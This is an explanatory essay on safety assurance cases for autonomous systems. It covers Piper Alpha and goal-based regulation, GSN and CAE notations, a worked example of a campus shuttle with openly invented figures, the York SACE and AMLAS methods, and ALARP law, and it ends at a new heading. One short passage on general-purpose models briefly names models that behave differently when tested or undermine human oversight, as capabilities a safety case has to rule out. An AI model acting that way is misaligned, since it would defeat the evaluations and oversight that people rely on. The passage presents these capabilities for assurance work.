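# Safety assurance cases for autonomous systems: justification before deployment and responsibility for continued safety

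## What a safety assurance case is and why autonomy changes it

A safety assurance case, or safety case, is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a defined use in a defined environment. The people who build or run a hazardous system write the case, and someone else, often a regulator, examines it and decides whether the system may go into service. Oil companies write safety cases for their platforms, and developers of driverless cars now write them for their vehicles. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026), a method from the University of York, uses a common wording that also requires the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid".

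Each part of the definition restricts what the people writing a safety case can claim. They have to state where the system begins and ends (for example, whether it includes the remote staff who help a stranded vehicle), what people will use it for, and where. The evidence might be a million miles of test driving. The argument is the reasoning for why those miles support a conclusion about safety, for instance because the test roads resemble the roads on which the vehicle will carry passengers. Without that reasoning, a reader can't tell whether the mileage supports the conclusion.

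A knee-high robot that carries parcels along the footpaths of a university campus can illustrate the main terms. A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm, such as the robot rolling toward a pedestrian its sensors have missed. *Risk* combines the likelihood of the harm with its severity, perhaps a fall and a broken wrist once in several thousand trips. To reduce the risk, the builders cap the speed at walking pace, add another type of sensor and fit a bumper that cuts the motor on contact. The risk that remains is the *residual risk*. The *operating domain* is the set of conditions they designed the robot for, such as this campus in daylight without ice. The assurance case holds only within that domain. If the paths freeze, the robot may still be safe, but the case no longer supports that conclusion.

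Every system in operation carries some residual risk. Ryan Conmy, Porter and Habli (2023) point out in *Safety engineering, role responsibility and lessons from the Uber ATG Tempe Accident* that an aircraft would be safest on the ground, but an airline has to fly it. They take "acceptably safe" to require both that the risk is tolerable and that the builders have reduced it as far as practicable. A tolerable risk that could easily be reduced fails that test unless the builders can justify leaving it as it is.

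### From following rules to arguing for safety

Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, but the practice became well known because of a disaster on an oil platform. On 6 July 1988 an explosion in the gas compression module of Piper Alpha, in the North Sea, started a series of fires that destroyed the platform and killed 167 men. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry, and the Energy Secretary, John Wakeham, presented its report to Parliament on 12 November 1990. According to Wakeham's statement in Hansard (1990), Cullen traced the disaster to failures of communication and weak management control at Occidental, the operator. Government inspectors had visited Piper Alpha regularly and found deficiencies, some of which had led to a successful prosecution. But Cullen thought the inspection system paid too little attention to how the company managed safety from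 day to day.

His main recommendation made it the operator's job to assess its own installation and present the result as a safety case. The case had to cover the operator's safety management system (the company's standing processes for controlling risk), its control of major hazards, and the means of refuge and escape. A new installation could not start work until the regulator had accepted its case. New regulations would mostly set goals and leave the choice of measures to the operator.

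*Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016), a review of the practice in six British industries, describes this as a move from prescriptive to goal-based regulation. Under prescriptive rules, a company claims safety because it has met the regulator's technical requirements. A rule might fix the capacity of a fire pump. A goal might be that everyone aboard can survive a fire for long enough to get off, and the company has to show that its pumps, walls and drills achieve this. Critics of prescription complained that companies could comply without understanding their risks, and that fixed requirements could hold back industries whose technology changed quickly. Both complaints apply with some force to driverless cars. But a company that chooses its own argument can choose a flattering one, so somebody competent has to check it.

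Parliament's new regime took effect in stages. After 30 November 1995, nobody could lawfully operate an installation on the UK continental shelf without an accepted safety case, according to the Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). Researchers from Aberdeen University surveyed 21 companies for the evaluation. Nine acknowledged that the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems, while most of the others credited Cullen's report. Managers broadly supported the idea but complained about the paperwork. The regime had cost the industry an estimated £1.2 to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995.

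The evaluation also reported a substantial reduction in risk, but this finding deserves some caution because it was based on risk estimates in a limited number of the safety cases rather than on accident counts. Two decades later, Sujan and colleagues were still calling for research into whether safety cases work and what they cost.

The practice spread anyway. A 1996 revision of the British defence standard made the safety case an essential part of buying military equipment, and requirements for ships, aircraft and land systems followed. Railways use safety cases too. In medicine, the concept has gained acceptance mainly for devices, such as infusion pumps, and for information systems.

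Typically, the manufacturer or operator writes the case, independent safety assessors challenge it, and the regulator decides. THIS Institute's *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?* describes how the regulator may grant a licence to operate, or request further assessment or further reduction of risk. Cullen thought a company should write the case primarily to assure itself that it has been systematic about safety, and only secondarily to satisfy the regulator. Companies can easily lose sight of this. The Health Foundation's *Using safety cases in industry and healthcare* lists common ways it happens: the case becomes a paper exercise, it stops reflecting everyday practice, or the wrong people write it.

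### What changes when the operator leaves

An autonomous system makes safety-relevant decisions in operation without a human making or confirming each one. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues argue that existing safety processes still apply but that engineers must supplement them, above all where machine learning handles perception and decisions. Hawkins and colleagues specify where extra work is needed. Any safety case needs a list of hazards, for example, but one for an autonomous system also needs an extended argument that the list is good enough, that the operating context is adequately described, and that the system stays safe if it strays outside that context.

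Autonomy adds work to a safety case because a human operator is also a safety measure. A driver who sees a ball roll into the road slows down in case a child follows, and the car's developers don't have to specify this. Without a driver, the car slows down only if its developers' earlier decisions have made it do so. Ryan Conmy and colleagues list some of these decisions: how broad and deep the training data should be, how well a learned component must perform, how much of the system's behaviour the tests should cover, and how to set up the tests.

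They give the example of a database of more than 100,000 pictures of road signs, some of them wrongly labelled. The people who assembled it never expected anyone to use it for a safety-critical purpose. Engineers train a car's sign classifier on it and cannot feasibly check every picture by hand. Later the car fails to recognise a stop sign from a certain angle, and there is an accident. An investigator would ask what a human driver did at the junction, but here the decision that mattered may have been the choice of dataset, made by someone who had never seen the junction.

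Learned components add a further difficulty because they have no complete specification to test them against. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a vision system that assigns an 83% probability to a pedestrian occupying part of a video frame. In the next frame, which looks the same to a human, it gives the same object a 26% probability of being a person and 67% of being a road sign. Developers use machine learning because they cannot write down rules for what a pedestrian looks like. The lack of rules later makes it hard to show that the learned behaviour matches what they wanted.

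The environment is also hard to specify, because a city street contains too many kinds of people, vehicles and movements for anyone to list. It changes, too, as new forms of transport appear and pedestrians adjust their behaviour once driverless cars are common. Traditional automotive safety engineering deals mainly with broken parts. A newer standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise when every part works as designed but the design is inadequate for the conditions, such as a camera that performs poorly in difficult light. Engineers search for such conditions, handle those they find, and argue that the ones they haven't found are sufficiently unlikely. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, object that the standard gives no guidance on how to set a numerical threshold for "sufficiently", and that for complex systems some unknown conditions will inevitably remain. They conclude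 that technical measures alone cannot reduce the residual risk to a tolerable level. Operating procedures, management and regulation have to contribute, so a safety case confined to the vehicle's hardware and software omits some of the measures that keep it safe.

Developers can also shrink the problem by limiting where and how a vehicle drives. They can confine it to stretches of motorway in good weather and prevent it from overtaking, or confine it to a district for which they have detailed maps and test data. This works, but it makes the vehicle less useful.

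### Three gaps between people and outcomes

Burton and colleagues attribute the problem to the complexity of the environment, the complexity of the system, and the transfer of decisions from people to the system. Together these create what they call the semantic, responsibility and liability gaps. They examine each gap in two examples, automated driving and AI Clinician, a system that recommends treatment for patients with sepsis in intensive care. A doctor still decides whether to follow the recommendation, so AI Clinician is advisory and at the lower end of the spectrum of autonomy.

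The *semantic gap* is the difference between what people intend a system to do and what they manage to specify. AI Clinician is intended to treat and cure patients, but its developers had to turn that intention into something a computer could optimise. The system sorts each patient into one of 750 states on the basis of 48 variables, and recommends doses of fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. It considers the patient's present state and ignores their history. It also uses only what staff have entered in the electronic record, and some fluid loss is never recorded, so it may recommend more fluid even when a doctor can see that the patient is already waterlogged. Testing the advice directly, by following it, might harm patients, so the developers estimated the expected value of the system's choices from records of what clinicians had done. To do this, they had to model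 the clinicians as if they too ignored the patient's history.

The *responsibility gap* lies between causing harm and deserving blame for it. People ordinarily deserve blame only for what they could control and could have understood, and with an autonomous system there may be nobody who met both conditions. The gap is narrower for AI Clinician because a doctor makes the final decision, but it remains. A busy doctor may stop questioning the recommendations, and a doctor who works out every treatment independently gets little from the system. Burton and colleagues add that negligent ignorance does not excuse a manufacturer. Whether it deserves blame therefore depends largely on what it did to identify the risks, and a safety case is the natural place to record that.

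A *liability gap* arises when someone is harmed but nobody is legally required to compensate them. Burton and colleagues examine this gap under English law. If a delivery company's driver negligently injures a cyclist, the company must compensate the cyclist even if it did nothing wrong itself, because employers are liable for their employees' negligence. If an automated system replaces the driver, the cyclist can no longer claim on this basis, since the system is not a legal person and cannot be negligent. The cyclist can try to prove that the company itself was at fault, or can sue the manufacturer. But a manufacturer has a defence if the defect arose after it supplied the product, which is a serious obstacle to a claim when the system keeps learning or the streets around it change. A 2018 British statute addresses this problem for automated vehicles by making the insurer liable, but it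 does not cover patients harmed by automated systems in hospitals.

Better engineering and a narrower operating domain can shrink the semantic gap, and a safety case can show by how much. Test evidence cannot secure compensation for victims, which is a matter for legislators. Burton and colleagues nevertheless want the case to cover all three gaps, explaining how its developers identified and addressed them and how moral and legal responsibility is divided among the manufacturer, the operator and the user. They also expect the first version of a case to misjudge the gaps, so someone must compare it with what happens in service and correct it.

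This gives the safety case of an autonomous system two jobs. It has to justify, before anyone is exposed to the system, that the residual risk is tolerable and that the builders did what could reasonably be asked of them. It also has to establish who must keep the system safe afterwards, which Ryan Conmy and colleagues call forward-looking responsibility. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, likewise want a case to address both whether a system is trustworthy enough for its first deployment and whether it will stay so as threats and surroundings change. Current practice gives more attention to the first job. The top claim in the York method covers the system's entire operational life, but the method's activities all take place before deployment. Ryan Conmy and colleagues also observe that safety engineering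 usually leaves responsibility implicit. The questions are therefore how much an argument written before deployment can justify, and how the same document can commit particular people to keeping the system safe afterwards.

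## How the argument is structured

A safety case can run to hundreds of pages, and a missing step is easy to overlook in continuous prose. Engineers therefore often draw the argument as a diagram and attach the supporting test logs and analyses. Two common notations are Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE). In both, the argument starts from the claim that the system is acceptably safe and works down to the evidence.

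### Two notations

GSN has six basic elements. A *goal* (a rectangle) is a claim the writer wants the reader to accept, such as "the vehicle stops within 12 metres". A *strategy* (a parallelogram) describes how the writer splits a goal into smaller goals, for instance by taking the hazards one at a time. A *solution* (a circle) points to an item of evidence. The other three elements qualify these. *Context* gives the definitions and conditions under which a goal applies. An *assumption* is something the writer takes as true without arguing for it, and a *justification* explains why a strategy or requirement is reasonable.

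Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) has only three elements. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. An argument is the rule that connects the claim to whatever supports it, and evidence is an artefact that establishes facts people can trust.

GSN shows more clearly what a claim depends on, because assumptions and context have their own shapes in the diagram and a reviewer can check whether each one is true. But a GSN strategy may describe only how the writer divided a goal, leaving the reader to judge whether the smaller goals add up to the larger one. CAE requires a rule at each step, so the writer has to explain why the support is enough. Assumptions are easier to overlook in CAE, because the writer has to fit them into the wording of a claim or add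 them as further claims.

### A worked example

The following example and all its figures are invented. A hospital wants 12 driverless shuttles to carry patients and visitors along a fixed route around its campus at up to 25 km/h. Together they will cover 480,000 km a year, or 40,000 km each. A pedestrian detector trained on labelled camera images sends people's positions to the control software. A separate laser scanner triggers the brakes if anything is close ahead.

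Suppose a pedestrian steps into a shuttle's path. At 25 km/h the shuttle travels 6.94 metres every second. If half a second passes between detection and braking, and the brakes then slow the shuttle by 3 metres per second every second, it needs 6.94 × 0.5 + 6.94² / (2 × 3) metres to stop, or about 11.5 metres. The detector therefore has to report the pedestrian before the shuttle comes that close. In GSN terms, the argument from the top claim down to one set of test results looks like this:

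- Goal 1: The 12 shuttles are acceptably safe to operate on the campus route.
  - Context 1: The operating domain is the fixed route, without snow or ice, at no more than 25 km/h. The fleet covers 480,000 km a year.
  - Context 2: "Acceptably safe" has the meaning that the operating company and its assessors have agreed in writing.
  - Strategy 1: Take each hazardous scenario in turn.
    - Assumption 1: The developers' list contains every scenario that matters.
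    - Goal 2: The risk of hitting a pedestrian who steps into a shuttle's path is acceptably low. (Passenger falls, fires and other scenarios have goals of their own.)
      - Assumption 2: The pedestrian is in view from at least 15 metres away.
      - Strategy 2: Show that the shuttle detects the pedestrian early enough and then stops in time.
        - Justification 1: A shuttle that needs 11.5 metres to stop will not reach a pedestrian it has detected from further away.
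        - Goal 3: After detection, the shuttle stops within 11.5 metres. (Brake tests would support this.)
          - Assumption 3: The half-second delay and the braking rate hold for every shuttle in service, including on wet tarmac.
        - Goal 4: The detector reports pedestrians before the shuttle is within 11.5 metres of them, missing no more than one in 1,000.
          - Context 3: One in 1,000 is the detector's share of the agreed risk. The laser scanner deals with some of the people it misses.
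          - Assumption 4: The camera is clean and correctly aligned.
          - Strategy 3: Argue from tests on the campus route.
            - Assumption 5: The test encounters resemble those in service, including people in wheelchairs and on crutches.
            - Assumption 6: The encounters are independent of one another.
            - Assumption 7: The shuttles in service use the same detector and cameras as those in the tests.
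            - Goal 5: In 3,000 test encounters, the detector missed nobody.
              - Solution 1: The test results and the log of how the engineers obtained them.

The CAE version of the last step makes the reasoning easier to check. The claim is that the detector misses no more than one pedestrian in 1,000, and the evidence is 3,000 encounters without a miss. The argument is that a detector that missed exactly one in 1,000 would have only about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 independent encounters without a miss, since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05, and a worse detector would have a smaller chance. The calculation depends on Assumption 6. If the engineers had asked 60 colleagues to walk past 50 times each, a detector that handled those 60 people well might still miss many others, and the 5% figure would mean very little.

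In this branch of the argument alone, one set of test results supports Goal 1 only if seven assumptions hold. Some are facts about the tests, which the engineers can check. Others, such as the assumption that the cameras are clean, depend on what people do every morning once the service has opened.

### The York guidance, stage by stage

The York method (SACE) helps developers build such an argument in eight stages. For each stage, Hawkins and colleagues provide a *pattern*, a piece of GSN with blanks in curly brackets for developers to fill in. They also mark points where developers must argue separately for confidence in something the main argument relies on. One of these points is at Assumption 1, which states that the list of scenarios is complete.

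Each stage ends with a filled-in pattern, in addition to the documents in this table:

| Stage | What the developers must produce | Where it attaches to the shuttle's argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | A description of the autonomous capabilities; validated descriptions of the operating domain and operating scenarios | Context 1 |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | An analysis of the system's decisions; a validated list of hazardous scenarios | Assumption 1, which an argument now replaces |
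| 3. Safe operating concept | Safety requirements for the whole system, with any restricted modes, and a justification that they are enough | Context 2 and Goal 2 |
| 4. Safety requirements | Requirements for each level of the design, and a justification that they keep the intent of the level above | The step from Goal 2 to Goals 3 and 4 |
| 5. Design | The design at each level, a log of decisions, their justification and a review | Context 3, which relies on the laser scanner |
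| 6. Hazardous failures | A safety analysis of the design, with measures against each failure | Further goals beside Goals 3 and 4 |
| 7. Operation out of context | Analyses of leaving the operating domain, a way to recognise its boundary and a tested strategy for minimising risk outside it | A second branch beside Goal 1 |
| 8. Verification | A strategy, a plan, a log and results | Strategy 3 down to Solution 1 |

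In the first stage, the developers must decide how finely to describe the operating domain. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a shuttle bus in a pedestrianised area. A description that lists only "people" overlooks differences between children and adults that affect safety. On a hospital campus, the developers would probably need to add wheelchair users and patients pushing drip stands. But every addition multiplies the combinations to analyse, and too much detail makes the analysis intractable.

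In the second stage, the analysts take each point where the system has to choose and list what is actually there, what the system believes is there, and what it could do. They then work out the result of each combination. If a pedestrian is in the path and the shuttle doesn't know it, carrying on leads to a collision. It is easier to forget the reverse error, where the path is clear but the shuttle believes someone is there and may brake hard enough to throw a standing passenger to the floor. Doing nothing can also be hazardous. In another of their examples, an autonomous insulin pump correctly registers that a patient's blood sugar is rising but leaves the dose unchanged.

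The analysts then write each hazardous scenario in a fixed form: what the system is doing, the state of its surroundings, and the decision it takes. The form leaves out the system's belief, because a mistaken belief is only one possible cause of the bad decision.

In the third stage the developers state how the system must behave to control these scenarios. The requirements concern behaviour visible from outside, so the shuttle would be required to stop before reaching a pedestrian. Requirements on the brakes would come later. This stage also covers restricted modes for use after a fault. Hawkins and colleagues describe a passenger shuttle that loses its long-range sensors and uses its short-range ones to take its passengers to a safe place at low speed. If the campus shuttles could detect people only 8 metres ahead after such a fault, the earlier formula would limit them to about 20 km/h.

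Stages four to six form a loop that the developers repeat at each level of the design, from the whole vehicle down to single components. They divide the requirements among the parts, design the parts, and examine how the design itself could cause harm. If a bought-in camera doesn't meet its requirement, they change the design and divide the requirements again. Adding a second camera of the same type might not help, because identical components fail on the same inputs. Under the method, backups should therefore differ from the components they back up, which is why the campus shuttles have a laser scanner.

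To find failures, the analysts can go through a list of guide words and ask what each would mean for a component. For a detector, "less" means it reports fewer objects than are present, and "part of" means it picks up only part of an object, such as the wheelchair without the patient's outstretched leg. Hawkins and colleagues add "erroneous but credible", for wrong information that looks plausible. In one of their examples, a passenger shuttle's cameras don't measure the distance to the footpath well in strong, low sunlight, so the shuttle may drive too close to people walking there. The developers can respond by changing the design, adding a requirement or restricting where and when the shuttle runs. After a design change they have to repeat the analysis, because the change may have introduced a new failure.

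The seventh stage deals with conditions the system was not designed for. The campus shuttles' domain excludes snow, but rain can turn to sleet and then to snow during a trip, so the shuttle has to recognise when it has left its domain. It may not be able to measure the boundary directly. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car that uses its windscreen wipers' rain sensor in place of a rainfall measurement. The car treats the threshold for rapid wiping as its limit because that threshold is safely below the real limit.

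Handing control to a person is one way to deal with an excursion, but it takes time. Hawkins and colleagues mention a finding that drivers needed around 35 seconds to stabilise an automated car's steering after taking over. At 25 km/h a shuttle would travel more than 240 metres in that time, so on a campus full of pedestrians it is probably safer for the shuttle to stop by itself.

The eighth stage produces the evidence at the bottom of the argument. Developers can test the real system, test it in simulation, or prove mathematically that a model of it always has some property. Testing can't cover every situation, and a proof holds only for the model. Hawkins and colleagues recommend using proofs cautiously for autonomous systems and combining them with tests.

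Nearly all the changes between the first version and version 1.1 of July 2026 are in this last stage. Hawkins and colleagues issued the first version in July 2022. Its single "verification log" contained the planned tests and the reasons for choosing them, and served as the evidence that the tests were sufficient. Version 1.1 splits this into a verification plan, which sets out the tests and why they are enough, and a log. The log records what the engineers did, who did it and when, which problems came up and how they fixed them.

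The argument pattern has changed to match. In 2022 the developers had to show that the system passed the tests, that there were enough tests, and that the test platform resembled the real system. Now they also have to show that the testers worked in a trustworthy way, with suitable skills and tools, and the log is the evidence for this. Under the old pattern, a reviewer of Solution 1 might never have learned that the engineers discarded 40 encounters because a camera had slipped, or that they reran some of them after adjusting the software.

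In 2022 the team expected to try the method on case studies "in the coming months" and add them to the document. Four years later, the new version still has only short illustrations and refers to the fuller case studies as planned. The patterns give developers a good list of what to argue, but the guidance does not yet include an example of a real system whose developers followed it from beginning to end.

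### The machine-learning component

The York method leaves the learned components to companion guidance called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). In the shuttle's argument, the switch to AMLAS comes at Goal 4. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) summarises AMLAS as six stages, which together support the claim that the model satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it in its defined environment.

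The first stage, scoping, connects the model with the hazards of the whole system. The shuttle's developers would explain how a missed pedestrian can lead to a collision and how the rest of the vehicle reduces that risk, so this stage attaches at Goal 4 and Context 3. The requirements stage turns the system's needs into something engineers can measure in a model. "Missing no more than one in 1,000" is measurable but incomplete, because a detector could meet it by reporting pedestrians everywhere. Habli and colleagues describe a satellite that looks for wildfires. Its developers required it to identify at least 95% of active fires in the images and to raise false alarms no more often than an existing service, which averaged 52 a month. The shuttle's developers would need a similar limit on false detections of pedestrians, because braking for them could make passengers fall.

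The data stage concerns whether the training and test data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For the shuttle, this stage supports Assumption 5. For example, a collection of street photographs may contain thousands of office workers and almost nobody in a hospital gown. Habli and colleagues describe a technique that scores each picture by how common its type is in the data. Pictures with unusual scores are more likely to lead to errors, so engineers examine what they have in common and collect or generate more like them.

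The learning stage covers the choice of model and how developers train it. Habli and colleagues report an experiment with a system that recommends treatment for sepsis, as AI Clinician does. A sudden change in the dose of vasopressors can seriously harm a patient. The trained system recommended a change of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute between consecutive doses in 756 of 2,160 cases (35%). Clinicians had made a change that large in 3% of the same cases.

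The researchers then gave the model information about the relative change in dose and added a penalty to the function that it minimises during training. The penalty, λ × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0), is zero for changes of up to 0.75 and grows with larger changes, and λ sets its weight. After retraining, the system recommended large changes in 8% of the cases. The penalty provides the link that a safety case needs at this point between a clinical hazard and one term in a formula. The result shows that the system resembled clinicians more closely in one respect, but it doesn't show whether patients would do better.

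In the verification stage, engineers test the finished model against its requirements. For the shuttle, this stage covers Strategy 3 and everything below it. Average accuracy is a poor guide. Habli and colleagues describe tests in which researchers gradually added haze to the pictures given to six image classifiers. All six classifiers became less accurate, but at different rates, so the best one on clear pictures was not the best at every level of haze. The shuttle's developers would therefore want separate results for mist and rain, even if the detector did well overall.

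The deployment stage covers the model once it is part of the real system, including later monitoring and updates. It is linked to Assumptions 4 and 7. A detector that passed every test on a workstation may perform differently with the shuttle's own camera and computer.

### Dividing the case between companies

The shuttle would more realistically involve three companies, although its argument reads as if one had done everything. A supplier sells the detector to a manufacturer, which builds the shuttles for a company that operates them on the campus. ExamAI, a German research project on testing and auditing AI, proposed modular cases for this situation. Each company defends the top claim of its own case, and the assumptions in one company's case become obligations for another.

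The detector's supplier would defend Goal 4, the claim that the detector misses no more than one pedestrian in 1,000 under stated conditions. The supplier knows nothing about the campus and makes no claim about it. The manufacturer would claim that the shuttle is acceptably safe on any route that meets a written list of conditions. The operating company would defend Goal 1, the claim about this service at this hospital.

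The supplier's claim depends on Assumption 4, that the camera is clean and correctly aligned. The manufacturer must therefore design a mount that doesn't slip, and the operating company must have somebody clean the lenses. The manufacturer assumes that pedestrians are in view from 15 metres away, so the operating company has to persuade the hospital to keep delivery vans from parking beside the route. The supplier can also have obligations to the other two. The operating company relies on Assumption 7, so the supplier must not change the detector without telling both of them.

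This division lets the supplier use its module for several customers, and lets each company argue about the things it controls and understands. GSN supports the division with a symbol for a goal that the writer relies on in one module but argues for in another.

Modular cases are most likely to fail where the modules meet. If the supplier tested its detector on pedestrians in city centres, "one in 1,000" would mean something different on a hospital campus, even though both modules use the same words. An assumption may also be left without anyone responsible for it. If nobody has agreed to keep the vans away, the service can be unsafe even if all three companies have sound arguments. Somebody has to go through every assumption and find the module that covers it. Naming the person within the company who will do the work is a further step, which depends on how the case treats roles.

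### Joining system and model arguments

The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument of Habli and colleagues also consists of modules, but it divides the case by subject. The top module is an ethical argument about who benefits from a system and who bears its risks. One or more arguments about the safety of whole systems support it and follow the York method's patterns. Each of these safety arguments rests on arguments about particular models. AMLAS provides the pattern for a model's argument if the developers trained that model for a specific purpose.

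In the shuttle's case, the ethical module's main claim would be that benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy are distributed equitably. One of its supporting claims is that nobody ends up in an unacceptable combination of roles, such as bearing the risk without any of the benefit. Passengers gain from the shuttles, but people who always walk across the campus gain little and face the risk of a collision. An argument about hazards alone might show that the risk to them is low, but it wouldn't address whether it is fair for them to bear it, or whether the hospital could give them something in return, such as better crossings.

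The links between the levels work in both directions. Requirements pass down from the vehicle to the detector and then to the data, but design choices at the system level can also reduce what the model has to achieve. Habli and colleagues give the example of a drone that uses a learned component to stabilise its flight. A simple monitor can block any unexpectedly large command before it reaches the propellers, so the developers have less to prove about the component. The campus shuttle's laser scanner has the same effect on Goal 4, but a developer who argued about the model alone could not take the scanner into account.

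The context can also show that a technically sound system would cause problems. Habli and colleagues mention a study of how intensive care nurses give drugs by infusion. The official procedure requires a written prescription first, but in an emergency a nurse may start the infusion on a doctor's spoken instruction and get the prescription afterwards. An automated system that required an electronic prescription first would follow the rules but might delay urgent treatment.

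The BIG argument also has a module for general-purpose models, such as large language models, that are not designed for one particular system. Habli and colleagues adapted its pattern from a proposal by Clymer and colleagues. For each worrying capability, the pattern calls for an argument either that the model cannot use it to cause an unacceptable outcome, or that controls make such an outcome sufficiently unlikely. The controls may include the model's own trained behaviour or supervision by another AI system that people have reason to trust. The developer has to define what counts as an unacceptable outcome.

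Such an argument can't replace the one about the system. Suppose the detector's supplier built its next version on a general-purpose model that interprets images and text. The model's developer might have good evidence that the model doesn't help people make weapons or behave differently when tested. But the developer has probably never considered a hospital campus, and none of this evidence concerns patients in wheelchairs. The supplier would still need the AMLAS argument for the detector, with the developer's argument for the model linked beneath it. Habli and colleagues regard some capabilities, such as undermining human oversight, as concerning wherever a model is used, and want developers to rule them out before anyone decides on an application.

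The lower half of the structure is better supported than the upper and outer parts. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that research on arguments for general-purpose models is at an early stage and has not yet been independently scrutinized. They also note that there are few practical methods for turning ethical principles into concrete requirements, and call for case studies with actual AI systems. The BIG argument shows which claims depend on which, but it is not yet known whether developers can support all of them for a real product.

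### What the published cases have in common

Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and structured safety arguments, collected up to August 2025. Most of the studies concern AI, but the review includes some older ones that set out general principles. Lee and colleagues grouped the claims into three types. The first type is that a system is safe, either outright or in comparison with another system. The second type holds only within stated limits, as the shuttle's Goal 1 does. The third type is based on what a system cannot do, for example because it has no internet connection.

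The most common combination in the literature was a conditional claim supported by empirical evidence such as test results. According to Lee and colleagues, this is often because nobody can directly establish how safe a system is in real use. Their classification lists about 40 studies that clearly use empirical evidence, 14 that use formal methods such as mathematical proof, and six that use evidence about how a model works internally. Some of this sorting required judgement. They looked mainly at academic publications, so the cases that companies submit to regulators could look different.

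They found three recurring weaknesses. The first concerns the standard of acceptability. Many authors claim a system is no worse than some baseline without saying whether anyone has established that the baseline is safe. The shuttle's operating company could make this mistake by claiming the service is at least as safe as the minibus it replaces. A reader would want to know the minibus's accident record and whether anyone had assessed it.

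The second weakness is that authors often cite tests as evidence without stating how independent, recent or reproducible they are, or how much of the intended use they cover. Solution 1 would have this weakness if it gave only the number 3,000 and left out who ran the tests and with which version of the software.

The third is that at most 10% of the studies connect claims to monitoring and management after release. For the shuttle, this would mean that no one checks Assumptions 2 to 7 after the service opens, although most of them can become false on any working day. Lee and colleagues propose reusable templates in which the writer must state the baseline or threshold, the quality criteria for the evidence, and the events that require a new check. For the shuttle, these events would include a software update or a new building beside the route.

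## What "acceptably safe" means

The top claim in the shuttles' argument is that they are "acceptably safe", and Context 2 leaves the operating company and its assessors to decide what that means. The definition from Ryan Conmy and colleagues requires that the risk is within tolerable limits and that the builders have reduced it as far as practicable. A system can meet either condition without meeting the other.

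Suppose the risk from the shuttles is well within the agreed limit, but an overgrown hedge hides pedestrians at one bend. The risk is tolerable but higher than it needs to be, because a gardener could cut the hedge back in an afternoon. Now suppose the hospital also wants shuttles to cross the forecourt of the emergency department, where people run out between parked ambulances. The developers fit the best sensors they can buy and slow the vehicles to walking pace, but the shuttles would still hit too many people. The hospital should keep the shuttles off the forecourt, even though the developers have done everything practicable.

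### How much risk is tolerable

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Britain, has put rough numbers on the first condition. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) suggested upper limits on a person's yearly chance of death of about 1 in 1,000 for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public on whom others impose the risk. HSE regarded a yearly chance below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

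To apply these limits to the campus, suppose the shuttles would kill one pedestrian per 50 million km. (All the shuttle figures are still invented.) The fleet covers 480,000 km a year, so we would expect 0.0096 deaths a year, or about one a century. If 5,000 people regularly walk on the campus and share the risk equally, each person's chance of being killed is about 1 in 520,000 a year, which is far below the limit.

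But equal sharing is a strong assumption. In its guidance for inspectors, HSE recommends assessing the risk to a hypothetical person, such as the one most exposed to the hazard. Several hypothetical people may be needed to cover different groups. On the campus, one might be a porter who crosses the route 20 times a day.

### Reasonable practicability

British safety law expresses the second condition as a duty to reduce risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The leading case is *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 1949 after a miner died when part of an underground roadway gave way. According to the charity CASCAIDr's summary of the case (2017), the Coal Mines Act 1911 obliged a mine owner to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. An owner who failed could escape civil liability only by proving that avoiding the failure had not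 been reasonably practicable.

Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" is narrower than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice of money, time or trouble needed to avert it, and may omit the measure only if the two are in *gross disproportion*, meaning that the risk is tiny compared with the sacrifice. Lord Justice Tucker added that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have.

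The test requires a measure unless *C* > *k* × *B*, where *C* is the cost of the measure, *B* is the value of the harm it prevents, and *k* is the factor at which the disproportion becomes gross. In ordinary cost-benefit analysis *k* is 1, so a measure that costs more than it is worth is not required. Under the Edwards test *k* is greater than 1, so, as HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* points out, a measure can cost more than its benefits and still be reasonably practicable.

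How far *k* should exceed 1 is a matter of judgement. HSE thinks *k* should rise with the level of risk, but acknowledges that no authoritative case has settled this and offers no formula. For the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, it suggested a factor of about 2 for low risks to the public, up to 3 for risks to workers and 10 for high risks. These figures are a starting point for argument and are not binding.

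The rules about what counts as a cost are firmer. The company can include installation, operation, maintenance and lost productivity, but it must subtract any savings the measure brings. It can't argue that it is unable to afford a measure, because HSE ignores a company's size and finances when it judges what is reasonably practicable. If several options are reasonably practicable, the company must choose the one that leaves the least risk, even if another is much cheaper.

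Most companies never need to do this arithmetic, because HSE usually compares their precautions with good practice that it already recognises as satisfying the law. For a new technology there may be no such practice, and the company then has to compare the risk with the sacrifice. It can't simply copy its competitors, since HSE warns that even a universal practice in an industry may fall short. A stricter standard also doesn't become compulsory just because a few companies have adopted it. If one robotaxi company fits five laser scanners to each car, this alone doesn't oblige the campus shuttles to carry five.

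### A second sensor for the shuttles

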